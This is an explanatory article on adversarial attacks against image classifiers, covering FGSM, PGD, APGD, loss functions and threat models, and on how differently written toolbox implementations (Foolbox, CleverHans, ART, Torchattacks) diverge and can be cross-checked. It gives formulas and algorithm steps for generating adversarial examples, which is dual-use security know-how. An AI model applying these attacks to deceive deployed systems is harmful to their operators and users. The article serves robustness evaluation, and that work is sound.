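# Cross-checking adversarial attack implementations across toolboxes

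## What does an adversarial attack measure, and what does a faulty one do to the result?

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model searches for a small change to an input that makes the model err. To measure how well a model withstands an attack, researchers run the attack on a set of test inputs and report how often the model still answers correctly. Many take the attack from a toolbox, a software library that offers many attacks through one interface. Well-known examples are Foolbox, CleverHans, ART (the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) and Torchattacks. Each contains its own code for the same attacks, and *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of about a hundred attack implementations, found that different versions of one attack can give significantly different results. In a cross-check, researchers run separately written versions of one attack on the same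 model and inputs and compare the results input by input. Interpreting the comparison requires knowing what an attack measures and which way a mistake in its code shifts the result.

### The attacker and the limits

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. In the best-known case, reprinted in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), an image classifier labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a change too small to notice. The case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attacked GoogLeNet, a network for recognising objects in photographs. They changed the image's colour values by .007 on the network's input scale, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

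Such a small change can work because its effects add up. If a unit in a network computes a weighted sum of $n$ input values, with weights of average size $m$, then moving every input by ε in the direction that raises the sum increases it by $\varepsilon m n$. With 150,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the sum grows by 10.5. Goodfellow and his co-authors concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions.

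Nobody can test a claim of robustness to "small" changes until "small" is defined. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore ask every defence to state a threat model, which limits the attacker's goal, knowledge of the model, and permitted changes. Without one, they argue, a claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker cannot look inside and may only be able to submit inputs and see the predicted probabilities or just the label.

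Threat models for images usually limit the size of the perturbation δ (the list of changes to all the pixel values), as measured by a norm. Suppose an attack changes four pixel values by 3, 0, −4 and 0 grey levels. The ℓ0 norm counts the values that changed, so it is 2. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes and gives 7, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length and gives 5, and the ℓ∞ norm takes the largest single change, which is 4. An ℓ0 limit leads to sparse changes in a few pixels, while an ℓ∞ limit leads to dense changes across the whole image. The perturbation budget ε is the largest value of the chosen norm that the threat model allows. If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255 lets every value change by up to 8 of the 255 grey levels.

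### How the search works

A classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss is $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives the correct class $y$. The loss is close to zero when $p_y$ is close to 1 and grows as $p_y$ falls. In training, developers adjust the model's weights to lower this loss. A white-box attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the input gradient, which measures how fast $L$ changes as each pixel value increases slightly. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

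The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced, uses that gradient once:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each pixel, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε. If the loss were exactly linear around the image, no other change within the ℓ∞ budget would raise it more. A targeted version subtracts the gradient of the loss for the desired wrong class. FGSM at ε = .25 drove a shallow classifier of handwritten digits to a 99.9% error rate, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) cautions that the method is designed to be fast rather than optimal.

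Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and returns to the permitted region after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the region. The 2017 paper prints the gradient at $x$, without the step index. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) includes the index, which the loop needs because the attack takes several steps in order to compute a new gradient at each new position. A full run goes as follows.

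1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within ε of it. Several random starts give the search several chances.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move each pixel value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project: under ℓ∞, set any value that has strayed more than ε from its original back to the limit.
5. Clip all values to the valid range, 0 to 1.
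6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times, then return an image, either the last one or the best one found on the way.

Mądry and colleagues trained one network against PGD with a budget of 8 grey levels and steps of 2. If the attack starts at the original image with those settings, a pixel of value 100 whose gradient stays positive goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth step takes it to 110, and the projection brings it back to 108. A pixel of value 250 goes to 252 and 254 and then stops at 255, because pixel values are clipped at 255 and the budget would allow 258.

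FGSM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks: they look for an error within a given ε. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error. As optimisation problems the two are

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\delta}\|\delta\| \ \text{ such that the model errs on } x+\delta,$$

both with the condition that $x+\delta$ is a valid image. A fixed-budget attack gives a yes or no for each image at one ε. A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image, and counting the images whose distance exceeds ε gives the accuracy at every ε at once. To draw the same curve with PGD, one must rerun it at each budget or search for the smallest budget that works on each image.

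The curve matters because a single point on it can mislead. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) notes that a figure such as 90% at ε = 4/255 does not show how the most easily attacked inputs behave. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues found that all ten of their ImageNet models moved at least two places in the ranking when they varied ε under ℓ∞.

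### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

In principle, a model's robust accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and goes on classifying correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can try every change. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, describe the exact check as computationally intractable in general, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly afterwards. Write $R^*$ for the true value and $R_a$ for the value that attack $a$ yields. As long as the attack stays within the threat model,

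$$R^*(\varepsilon) \le R_a(\varepsilon).$$

An image that counts towards $R^*$ is classified correctly under every permitted change, including the one the attack produces. But an image may be classified correctly under that change and misclassified under another, so the measured value can be higher than $R^*$. A better attack can only bring it down towards $R^*$. Minimum-norm attacks can also overestimate robustness, because the distance they find may be longer than the shortest that exists.

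Mądry and colleagues' results show how much measured accuracy depends on the attack. One of their networks, trained on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. At a budget of 8 grey levels, the same network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, later tested a CIFAR-10 model from the same group with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. They counted an input as robust only if every attack tried on it failed, and measured 44.04% for the model, compared with the reported 47.04%. In their main comparison, 48 of the 49 non-randomised models scored below their published values, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points.

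A successful attack produces an altered image that anyone can feed to the model and measure against the original. A failed attack is harder to interpret because it produces no comparable evidence. There may be no adversarial example within ε, but it's also possible that twenty steps were too few or that a programmer got a sign wrong. Scionis and colleagues point out that a high robust accuracy may reflect either a strong defence or a weak attack. Carlini and colleagues go further and write that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error in how someone applied them.

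Most coding errors therefore make the model look more robust than it is. Suppose a model correctly classifies all 100 images in a test set. A correct version of PGD causes it to misclassify 60, so the measured robust accuracy is 40%. A faulty version uses a step of 0.2 grey levels instead of the intended 2, so twenty steps from the original image cover only half of an eight-level budget. It causes 35 misclassifications, so the measured robust accuracy is 65%. The faulty code runs to the end, returns valid images and gives a plausible result, but that result is 25 points higher than the correct version's. Even 40% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might cause more misclassifications.

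The attack success rate is the share of inputs on which the attack causes an error. It is 60% or 35% in this example only because the model started with no mistakes. If the model had misclassified 10 of the 100 images beforehand and the attack had then caused errors on 54 of the other 90, the success rate would be 60% among the initially correct images, but robust accuracy over all 100 would be 36%. Papers differ on whether the original image must be correctly classified, so a success rate is hard to interpret unless the paper states which inputs it counts.

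Occasionally a reported accuracy is obviously too high to be true. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing only with FGSM. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell the pictures apart.

### Errors in the other direction

The inequality holds only if the attack respects the threat model. Code that exceeds ε, or produces pixel values below 0 or above 1, tests the model on inputs that the threat model rules out, so it can overstate the model's vulnerability. Suppose a third version of the attack succeeds on 70 of the 100 images, but on 10 of those 70 it changes some pixels by 10 grey levels when the limit is 8. The measured robust accuracy is 30%, but counting only the 60 valid successes gives 40%. Carlini and colleagues hold that a success outside the stated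 limits may be useful research but does not break the defence.

The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) treats clipping to the valid range as part of making an adversarial image. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes it as a setting that users could configure in an early release. Errors in the returned image, such as out-of-range pixels, are much easier to catch than a weak search, because users can measure the image's distance from the original and check its smallest and largest pixel values.

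### Lower bounds and masked gradients

For some models, true robust accuracy also has a known lower bound. A certified defence proves, for particular inputs, that no change within ε alters the model's answer, and the lower bound is the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and proved safe. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) notes that a certificate covers any attacker within the norm limit, whereas a measured value covers only the attacks tried. For one model of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein compare a verified lower bound of 93.32% with the 93.96% robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack. The true value lies within that 0.64-point range, well below the 96.38% that the model's paper had reported from attacks.

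A certified radius comes with a proof that no adversarial example exists within it, so if an attack drives accuracy below the certified value, either the attack has violated its constraints or the certificate is wrong. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses AutoAttack for this check, and every measured accuracy was above the corresponding certified value. The check is possible for few models, because certification is often computationally intractable even for networks of modest size.

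Without a certificate, a high score can be wrong even when the attack code is right. Gradient masking is a property of a model that makes its gradients useless to an attack although adversarial examples exist. Croce and Hein show one way it arises. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the logit and $p_i$ the probability of class $i$. If the model is so confident that the computer rounds $p_y$ to 1 and the other probabilities to 0, the whole expression is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant can produce this without changing a single prediction. On one CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% accuracy on unaltered images, an attack using cross-entropy left 79.67%, while the full AutoAttack set left 40.22%. For ordinary PGD on the same model, simply dividing the logits by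 a constant was enough to give a much more accurate estimate. Finding such a remedy means studying the particular defence and designing the attack around it, which researchers call an adaptive attack.

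## Why do researchers write the same attack again in another toolbox?

Researchers rewrite existing attacks to get code that runs well with their own models, to produce results that people can compare across papers, or to check the first version against a second. The last two goals conflict. Results are easiest to compare when everyone runs the same code, but then an error in that code affects every result, and comparing the results won't reveal it.

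### Comparability: CleverHans and Foolbox

CleverHans, the first library of adversarial attacks, appeared in 2016. Its developers wanted to supply reference implementations for others to use or compare against. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* explains that scores from different code are not comparable, because a high score may only reflect a weak attack. Even correct attack code can fail on a model with masked gradients, so the report goes too far when it adds that researchers who use CleverHans can be assured that high accuracy means a robust model.

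Shared code keeps results comparable only while it stays the same. If a bug affects benchmark results, the CleverHans developers raise the major version number when they fix it. They advise anyone comparing a model with an earlier publication to run the version that publication used. This makes the comparison fairer, but it can mean running code with a known error. For new results that won't be compared with earlier ones, they recommend the latest release.

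Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) gave two reasons for building a second toolbox, *Foolbox*. Code for most attacks was either unavailable or tied to a single framework, meaning a library such as PyTorch or TensorFlow for building neural networks and computing their gradients. Versions of the same attack also "often differ in many details", which made their results hard to compare. Foolbox therefore separated the attack from the model, using a small adapter for each framework to supply predictions and gradients in a standard form. With adapters for PyTorch, Keras, TensorFlow, Theano, Lasagne and MXNet, researchers could run the same attack code on models from different groups.

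The Foolbox developers also measured robustness by the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error, averaged over the test inputs, rather than by accuracy at a fixed ε. Because any one attack may miss the true minimum, Rauber and colleagues recommended running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest perturbation found for each input. If three attacks need changes of 5, 3 and 4 grey levels to make the model err on an image, the estimate for that image is 3.

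FGSM in CleverHans and FGSM in Foolbox used the same gradient, but they were different kinds of attack. The CleverHans version was a fixed-budget attack, which took ε as a setting and returned an image at that distance. The Foolbox version was a minimum-norm attack, which searched for the smallest step that produced an error.

### Convenience and speed

A team at RBC Borealis, a research lab, developed AdverTorch after starting work on robustness in 2017. The team preferred PyTorch, but CleverHans then supported only TensorFlow. Foolbox lacked both PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, a slow but powerful minimum-norm method, and it attacked images one at a time. Speed mattered because the team also wanted to do adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout training and teach it to classify the altered images correctly. *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) used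 PyTorch's dynamic graphs, which let programmers write an attack as ordinary step-by-step code.

Foolbox later added PGD in version 1.2.0, its own Carlini–Wagner attack in 1.6.0 and batch processing in 2.0.0, according to *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native* on Ecosyste.ms, a site that collects records of open-source projects. But it still passed data through NumPy, a numerical library that runs on the main processor. When a model ran on a graphics card, Foolbox had to copy data between the card and the main processor at each exchange, and much of the attack's arithmetic ran on the main processor.

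To remove this bottleneck, Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) rewrote all the attacks from scratch in *Foolbox Native*, also known as Foolbox 3. It uses a translation layer called *EagerPy* (Rauber, Bethge and Brendel, 2020). When an attack needs a sum or a gradient, EagerPy passes the operation to PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX, and the data stay in that framework's own format on the graphics card. The same attack code therefore runs on all three frameworks.

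Foolbox 3 is "much faster" than versions 1 and 2, according to the *Foolbox* page on PyPI, the Python package index. Neither Foolbox paper gives a timing, but there is indirect evidence in *Adversarial-Attacks-PyTorch*, the documentation for Torchattacks, where Kim timed ℓ∞ PGD on 50 CIFAR-10 images for three models. Foolbox took 0.06, 0.35 and 1.86 seconds, and ART took 0.44, 1.38 and 4.70. The Foolbox developers say that ART has the same performance trade-off as the original Foolbox, so it is plausible that Foolbox 3 is two to eight times faster than the original. This estimate is rough because Foolbox and ART also differ in other ways.

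The original Foolbox guaranteed that the images it returned were adversarial. The prototype, *foolbox-native*, dropped this guarantee in exchange for speed, so users had to check the images themselves.

Convenience also explains some newer projects. Kim designed Torchattacks to feel familiar to PyTorch users. In a description reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, AdvSecureNet's developers emphasise that it is actively maintained and can spread work over several graphics cards. Researchers may choose a toolbox for either of these features, even though neither makes an attack more accurate.

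### The toolboxes in late 2026

Several of the best-known toolboxes have not had a release in years. The release data below come from Snyk for CleverHans, PyUp for Foolbox, pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page for ART, Snyk's *advertorch* page for AdverTorch, Arch Linux's *python-torchattacks* (2023) for Torchattacks, and Ecosyste.ms' *adv-lib* page for AdvLib. The DeepRobust entry relies on Kim's list of related packages.

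| Toolbox | Maker | Frameworks | Focus | Latest release | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | CleverHans Lab, University of Toronto | PyTorch, TensorFlow 2, JAX | Reference implementations for benchmarks | 4.0.0, July 2021 | Ecosyste.ms: no commits in the latest year on record |
| Foolbox | Bethge Lab, Tübingen | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | One set of attacks for several frameworks | 3.3.4, March 2024 | No newer release by 1 December 2026 |
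| ART | IBM, now Linux Foundation AI & Data | TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and others | Machine-learning security in general | 1.20.1, July 2025 | No newer release by June 2026 |
| AdverTorch | RBC Borealis | PyTorch | Attacks, defences and adversarial training | 0.2.3, June 2020 | Ecosyste.ms: last recorded change September 2023 |
| Torchattacks | Hoki Kim | PyTorch | Attacks with a PyTorch-like interface | 3.5.1, as packaged by Arch Linux | Not confirmed |
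| DeepRobust | GitHub account DSE-MSU | PyTorch | Mainly attacks on graph neural networks | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| AdvLib | Jérôme Rony | PyTorch | Recent attacks, mostly minimum-norm | 0.2.2 on PyPI | Ecosyste.ms: last recorded change August 2025 |

ART has the widest scope. Besides adversarial examples, IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page lists tampering with training data, copying a model through queries, and extracting private information about its training data. PyPI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20* page lists support for libraries such as XGBoost, which builds decision trees rather than neural networks.

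### What makes two versions independent

Two versions of an attack can check each other only if they are unlikely to contain the same mistake. If a developer ports PGD code with a wrong step size to another framework line by line, the new version has the same error, and their matching results look like confirmation. A developer who writes a clean-room version, using only the published description, has no reason to repeat the error, and a different result gives both developers a reason to look for the cause.

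Sometimes the second toolbox wraps another toolbox's attack code instead of implementing the attack itself. Kim shows how to run a Foolbox attack and an ART attack through the Torchattacks interface. SecML's *CHANGELOG* (2020) records that users of this security library can run its evaluations with CleverHans attacks. Comparing such a wrapper with the toolbox it calls can expose wrong settings or a mistake in converting the data, but both run the same attack code. SecML-Torch, by contrast, includes native implementations.

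Comparisons within one toolbox need the same caution. Equal results from Foolbox 3 in PyTorch and TensorFlow are evidence about EagerPy's translation and the two frameworks, but an error in the shared attack code would appear in both runs. CleverHans 4 keeps its code for each framework in a separate directory, according to Ecosyste.ms, so its PyTorch and JAX versions can at least contain different errors. They are not independent, though, if a developer translated one from the other.

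A shared design is weaker evidence of a shared error. The Foolbox developers describe ART as "conceptually inspired" by the original Foolbox and say that Foolbox inspired AdverTorch too. This doesn't show that anyone copied attack code, but some of the same people worked on several toolboxes. Jonas Rauber, the first author of all three Foolbox and EagerPy papers, is also a co-author of the CleverHans report. Jérôme Rony, who wrote AdvLib, is on AdverTorch's list of contributors and is acknowledged as a Foolbox contributor in the Foolbox Native paper. Someone who misunderstands a paper can write the same mistake into two toolboxes without copying any code. Anyone planning a cross-check therefore needs to know who wrote each version of the attack and what they based it on.

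Some researchers publish their own attack through a toolbox. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge developed both Foolbox and the Boundary Attack, which needs only the model's predicted label, and added the attack to Foolbox 0.11.0. Foolbox holds the reference implementations of the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, another label-only attack. Foolbox's main authors did not invent HopSkipJump. Jianbo Chen, one of its inventors, contributed to both Foolbox and CleverHans, so versions in the two toolboxes may have come from the same person. AdvLib marks the attacks for which it contains the official code.

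An inventor's code can clarify what a paper leaves unclear, but it can also have bugs. Foolbox holds the reference implementation of the Brendel–Bethge attack, and Ecosyste.ms lists bug fixes to that attack in versions 3.0.2, 3.0.3 and 3.3.0. A copy that matched version 3.0.1 exactly would have reproduced the bugs those releases fixed.

Reimplementing an attack from its published description alone can also expose errors and gaps in that description. The CleverHans report gives the FGSM formula without the sign function. If the gradients at two pixels are 0.5 and 0.001 and ε is 0.3, FGSM raises both pixel values by 0.3. The formula in the report raises the first by 0.15 and the second by 0.0003. Foolbox offers the version without the sign function as a separate method, the Gradient Attack.

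The Jacobian-based saliency map attack repeatedly changes the pixel values that most favour a chosen wrong class. The main text of the CleverHans report describes changing one value at a time, but a footnote adds that the original paper and the CleverHans code select values in pairs. A developer who follows the main text and misses the footnote will write a different attack from the one in CleverHans. The 2017 Foolbox paper also describes changing only the highest-scoring value in each round.

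Verification is most clearly a deliberate aim in AdverTorch, whose developers test some of their attacks against Foolbox or CleverHans "to ensure correctness". Their saliency map attack and FastFeatureAttack passed against one version of CleverHans but failed against another, and the developers marked both tests as skipped while they investigated. The different results suggest that a change in CleverHans was the cause, but that change could have introduced an error or corrected one, so the failed tests don't show which toolbox was right.

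Such tests can also make the implementations less independent. If a developer adjusts new code until its output matches an older toolbox, the final agreement comes partly from the adjustment, and the developer may have replaced correct behaviour with the older toolbox's mistake. The first disagreement is more informative, so the developer needs to record it and settle it by consulting the paper or the attack's inventors.

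### The costs of rewriting

The most visible drawback of rewriting an attack is duplicated work. Rauber and colleagues explain that before EagerPy, developers had to support a single framework or write and maintain the same library several times. A single codebase saves that labour, but it removes the second version that might have exposed an error.

Old code also becomes harder to run. According to PyPI, the Foolbox developers test their toolbox with PyTorch 1.10.1, and CleverHans's developers list PyTorch 1.7 and Python 3.6. Newer versions may work, but the developers don't report testing them. CleverHans dropped TensorFlow 1 in version 4.0.0 and moved the old attacks to a separate directory. According to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* notes, ART removed TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, together with attacks that existed only for those frameworks. Anyone who wants to repeat an experiment with one of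 those attacks must install an older release. Cross-checks also become harder to run, since they too depend on old versions. AdverTorch's instructions for its comparison tests specify TensorFlow 1.11.0 and Foolbox 1.3.2.

An ageing toolbox can also be unsafe to run. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* describes a flaw in how one component of ART loads model files, which lets a malicious file run code on the evaluator's computer. The flaw affects versions up to and including 1.20.1. This matters in robustness testing because evaluators often need to load models that other people trained.

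Rewriting an attack does the most harm to research when nobody checks the new version against the original. Foolbox (2022) version 3.3.2 introduced AdamPGD, a form of PGD named after Adam, a method that adapts the size of each step using earlier gradients. According to the notes for version 3.3.3, the attack had not used Adam. Researchers who ran AdamPGD in version 3.3.2 would therefore have named the wrong algorithm in a paper. DEEPSEC, a platform that reimplemented many published attacks and defences, also had errors in its code and drew criticism for them.

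## Where do two versions of the same attack differ?

The formula for PGD fits on one line, but a programmer implementing it has to make about a dozen decisions, and two versions can differ on any of them. Some differences are errors, where the code contradicts the published algorithm, the threat model or its own documentation. For example, AdamPGD ran without the Adam optimizer. Others are defaults, which users can change but may never look at. The rest are design choices that the paper leaves open, so competent programmers can disagree about them.

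### Pixel values and the units of ε

An attack receives an image as an array of numbers, which may run from 0 to 255 or from 0 to 1. Many classifiers also normalise their inputs by subtracting a mean from each pixel value and dividing by a standard deviation. *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks*, a SecML-Torch tutorial on running PGD through several libraries, uses a CIFAR-10 classifier that normalises red with a mean of 0.4914 and a standard deviation of 0.2023, so the normalised red values run from about −2.4 to 2.5. The tutorial makes normalisation part of the model, so the attack works on values from 0 to 1 and ε is measured on that scale, as usual.

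If a programmer normalises the images before the attack, the same ε allows a different change. With a standard deviation of 0.2 and ε = 8/255, the attack moves each normalised value by up to 8/255. Converting back to the original scale multiplies that change by 0.2, so the real change is at most 1.6/255. This is a fifth of the intended budget, so the model looks more robust than it is. The right budget on the normalised scale would be 40/255.

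The same mistake can also make the model look less robust than it is. If the code clips normalised values to the range 0 to 1, it raises a black pixel from about −2.4 to 0, which is a mid-grey of 0.49 on the original scale. The pixel has then changed by 125 grey levels before the search begins. CleverHans's TensorFlow code can catch this because it checks that the inputs are within the user's declared range.

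Toolboxes also differ in the pixel ranges they accept and in how they scale ε. Torchattacks requires pixel values from 0 to 1. IBM's HEART library accepts either 0–1 or 0–255 as long as the settings match the data, according to its guide, *Projected Gradient Descent*. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.iterative_gradient_method* shows that MindArmour, a security library for the MindSpore framework, multiplies ε by the width of the valid range. On images with values from 0 to 255, ε = 8/255 allows a change of 8 grey levels in MindArmour, but only about a thirtieth of a grey level in a toolbox that doesn't scale ε.

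Users sometimes discover a mismatch when an image recorded as a successful attack doesn't fool their own model. The Foolbox *FAQ* gives inconsistent preprocessing as the most likely cause and suggests comparing the logits that the toolbox receives with the model's own.

### Labels, defaults and the starting point

An untargeted attack needs a label to move away from. Torchattacks requires the user to supply it, while ART and CleverHans use the model's prediction if the user leaves it out. This matters for images that the model already gets wrong. If the model mistakes a cat for a dog, the attack pushes the image away from "dog" and may push it into "cat", in which case an evaluator comparing predictions with the true labels will count the image as robust. ART's developers chose this fallback to avoid "label leaking", in which a change computed from the true label reveals that label to the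 model. The choice is defensible, but anyone measuring robust accuracy should pass the true labels.

The table lists the default settings for ℓ∞ PGD, taken from the documentation of Foolbox 3 and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and from the code of Torchattacks and CleverHans. The CleverHans column describes its older TensorFlow version. An adapted copy of the later PyTorch version, IRT SystemX's *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.projected_gradient_descent*, has no defaults for ε, step size, number of steps or norm.

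| Setting | Foolbox 3 | ART | Torchattacks | CleverHans (TensorFlow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | No default | 0.3 | 8/255 | 0.3 |
| Step size | ε/30 | 0.1 | 2/255 | 0.05 |
| Number of steps | 40 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Steps × step size | 1.33ε | 33.3ε | 2.5ε | 1.67ε |
| Starting point | Random | Original image | Random | Random |

A budget of 0.3 is common for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. On a colour photograph, it is 76.5 grey levels, almost ten times the Torchattacks budget. ART also keeps the default of 0.3 when the user switches to another norm. Under ℓ2 this budget is small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each by only 1.4 grey levels.

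ART starts from the original image, and the other three start from a random point within ε of it. Foolbox 2 described its PGD as "without random start", so a paper that names only "PGD from Foolbox" doesn't specify the starting point. Many researchers call PGD without a random start the basic iterative method, or BIM. In Foolbox 3, choosing BIM instead of PGD also switches from 40 steps of size ε/30 to ten steps of size ε/5.

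The total distance in the table matters more with a random start. A pixel that starts at −ε has to move 2ε to reach +ε, but Foolbox's default steps add up to only 1.33ε. If a pixel's best value is at one end of its permitted range, about a third of random starts in Foolbox and a sixth in CleverHans are too far away to reach it, even if every gradient points the right way. The attacks can still succeed, because a model may misclassify an image well before its pixels reach their limits, but adding a random start without adding steps can weaken the search.

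The IRT SystemX copy contains an error at this stage. Unless the user sets an optional range, the code draws each pixel's starting change from between ε and ε instead of between −ε and ε. Every pixel therefore starts with a change of exactly +ε, unless the code clips it. The attack still runs and stays within the budget, but repeating it doesn't produce new random starts. Each run begins from the same point and, if the model is deterministic, gives the same result.

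### Step size and number of steps

Suppose the nearest adversarial example requires some pixel to change by 8/255. Ten steps of 0.5/255 from the original image can move a pixel by at most 5/255, so the attack must fail, however good its gradients are. It would need at least 16 steps.

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) recreated a published evaluation with nearly the same flaw. The attack, on a defence that combines several different networks, took ten steps of 0.003 with a budget of 0.031, so it could move at most 0.030 from the original image. The defence's accuracy on 100 images was 48%, but it fell to zero when Pintor and colleagues raised the number of steps to 100. The missing 0.001 can hardly explain such a drop. More steps also let the attack correct its course, which it can't do in ten steps along a nearly straight line.

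Steps can also be too large. An evaluator who lowers ART's ε to 8/255 needs to lower the step size as well, because the default of 0.1 is 25.5 grey levels, while the permitted range from −ε to +ε spans only 16. Each step would move every pixel with a nonzero gradient to one of its limits, so the attack would never try the values in between. CleverHans rejects a step larger than ε, and Foolbox avoids the problem by defining the step as a fraction of ε rather than an absolute value. This difference is a design choice, but it means that copying a step size from one toolbox to another can change the attack.

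A single page of documentation can contain two versions of an attack. The default step size in Torchattacks is 2/255, but the usage example in the same file sets it to 1/255. Someone who copies the example gets an attack whose ten steps are each half the default size.

Default effort differs more for some other attacks. The elastic-net attack, a relative of Carlini–Wagner, looks for changes that are small in a mixture of ℓ1 and ℓ2. Foolbox and ART both run its inner search up to nine times, but Foolbox allows 10,000 steps in each search and ART allows 100. DeepFool estimates where the model's decision changes and moves the image slightly past that point. The default overshoot setting is 0.02 in Foolbox and 0.000001 in ART. Defaults also change between versions of a toolbox. An earlier version of the Foolbox documentation listed ten steps for DDN, a minimum-norm attack, and the current one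 lists 100.

Better tuning of a fixed step has limits. Croce and Hein ran PGD with a momentum term for 1,000 steps at seven different step sizes on four robust models. The loss levelled off after a few steps except at extremely small step sizes, and those gave no better results. The number of steps alone is therefore a poor guide to an attack's strength. Their alternative, APGD, adjusts the step size as it goes:

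1. Start with a step of 2ε and keep a record of the point with the highest loss so far.
2. Pause at fixed checkpoints, which come closer together as the run goes on. In a run of 100 steps they fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
3. Halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size did not change at that checkpoint.
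4. After halving, continue from the best point on record.

APGD's large early steps explore the permitted region, and its small later steps refine the best point. The user chooses only the total number of steps, so two people running APGD have fewer settings that could differ.

### The loss

At each step the attack computes the gradient of a loss, and three losses are in common use. Write $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$, $y$ for the correct class, $h$ for the highest logit among the wrong classes, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ for the highest and third-highest logits of all. The cross-entropy loss, the logit-difference loss (often called CW, after Carlini and Wagner) and the difference-of-logits-ratio loss (DLR) are

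$$\mathrm{CE} = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - z_y, \qquad \mathrm{CW} = h - z_y, \qquad \mathrm{DLR} = \frac{h - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Suppose a model with three classes gives logits of 12, 9 and 4, and the first class is correct. Then CE is about 0.05, CW is −3 and DLR is −3/8. Multiplying all the logits by 100 makes CE and its gradient round to zero, as in the earlier example of gradient masking, while CW becomes −300 and DLR stays at −3/8.

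Attacks that use the cross-entropy loss stall on extremely confident models. The CW loss avoids this but still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein warn that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradients too, for instance by making them so small that the computer rounds them to zero. They designed the DLR loss so that multiplying the logits by a positive constant or adding a constant to them doesn't change it.

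DLR stalls when its denominator is nearly zero. Pintor and colleagues found this in a defence that rejects suspicious inputs and tends to score all classes equally when an input looks unlike its training data. The defence kept 20% accuracy against APGD with DLR, but 2% against APGD with cross-entropy. The DLR formula also needs a third-highest logit, so it can't work on a two-class model.

Croce and Hein's targeted version of the loss replaces the highest wrong logit with the logit $z_t$ of the target class, and replaces $z_{(3)}$ in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits. Without the change to the denominator, the numerator would be exactly minus the denominator wherever the correct class ranks first and the target third, so the loss would be −1 and its gradient zero.

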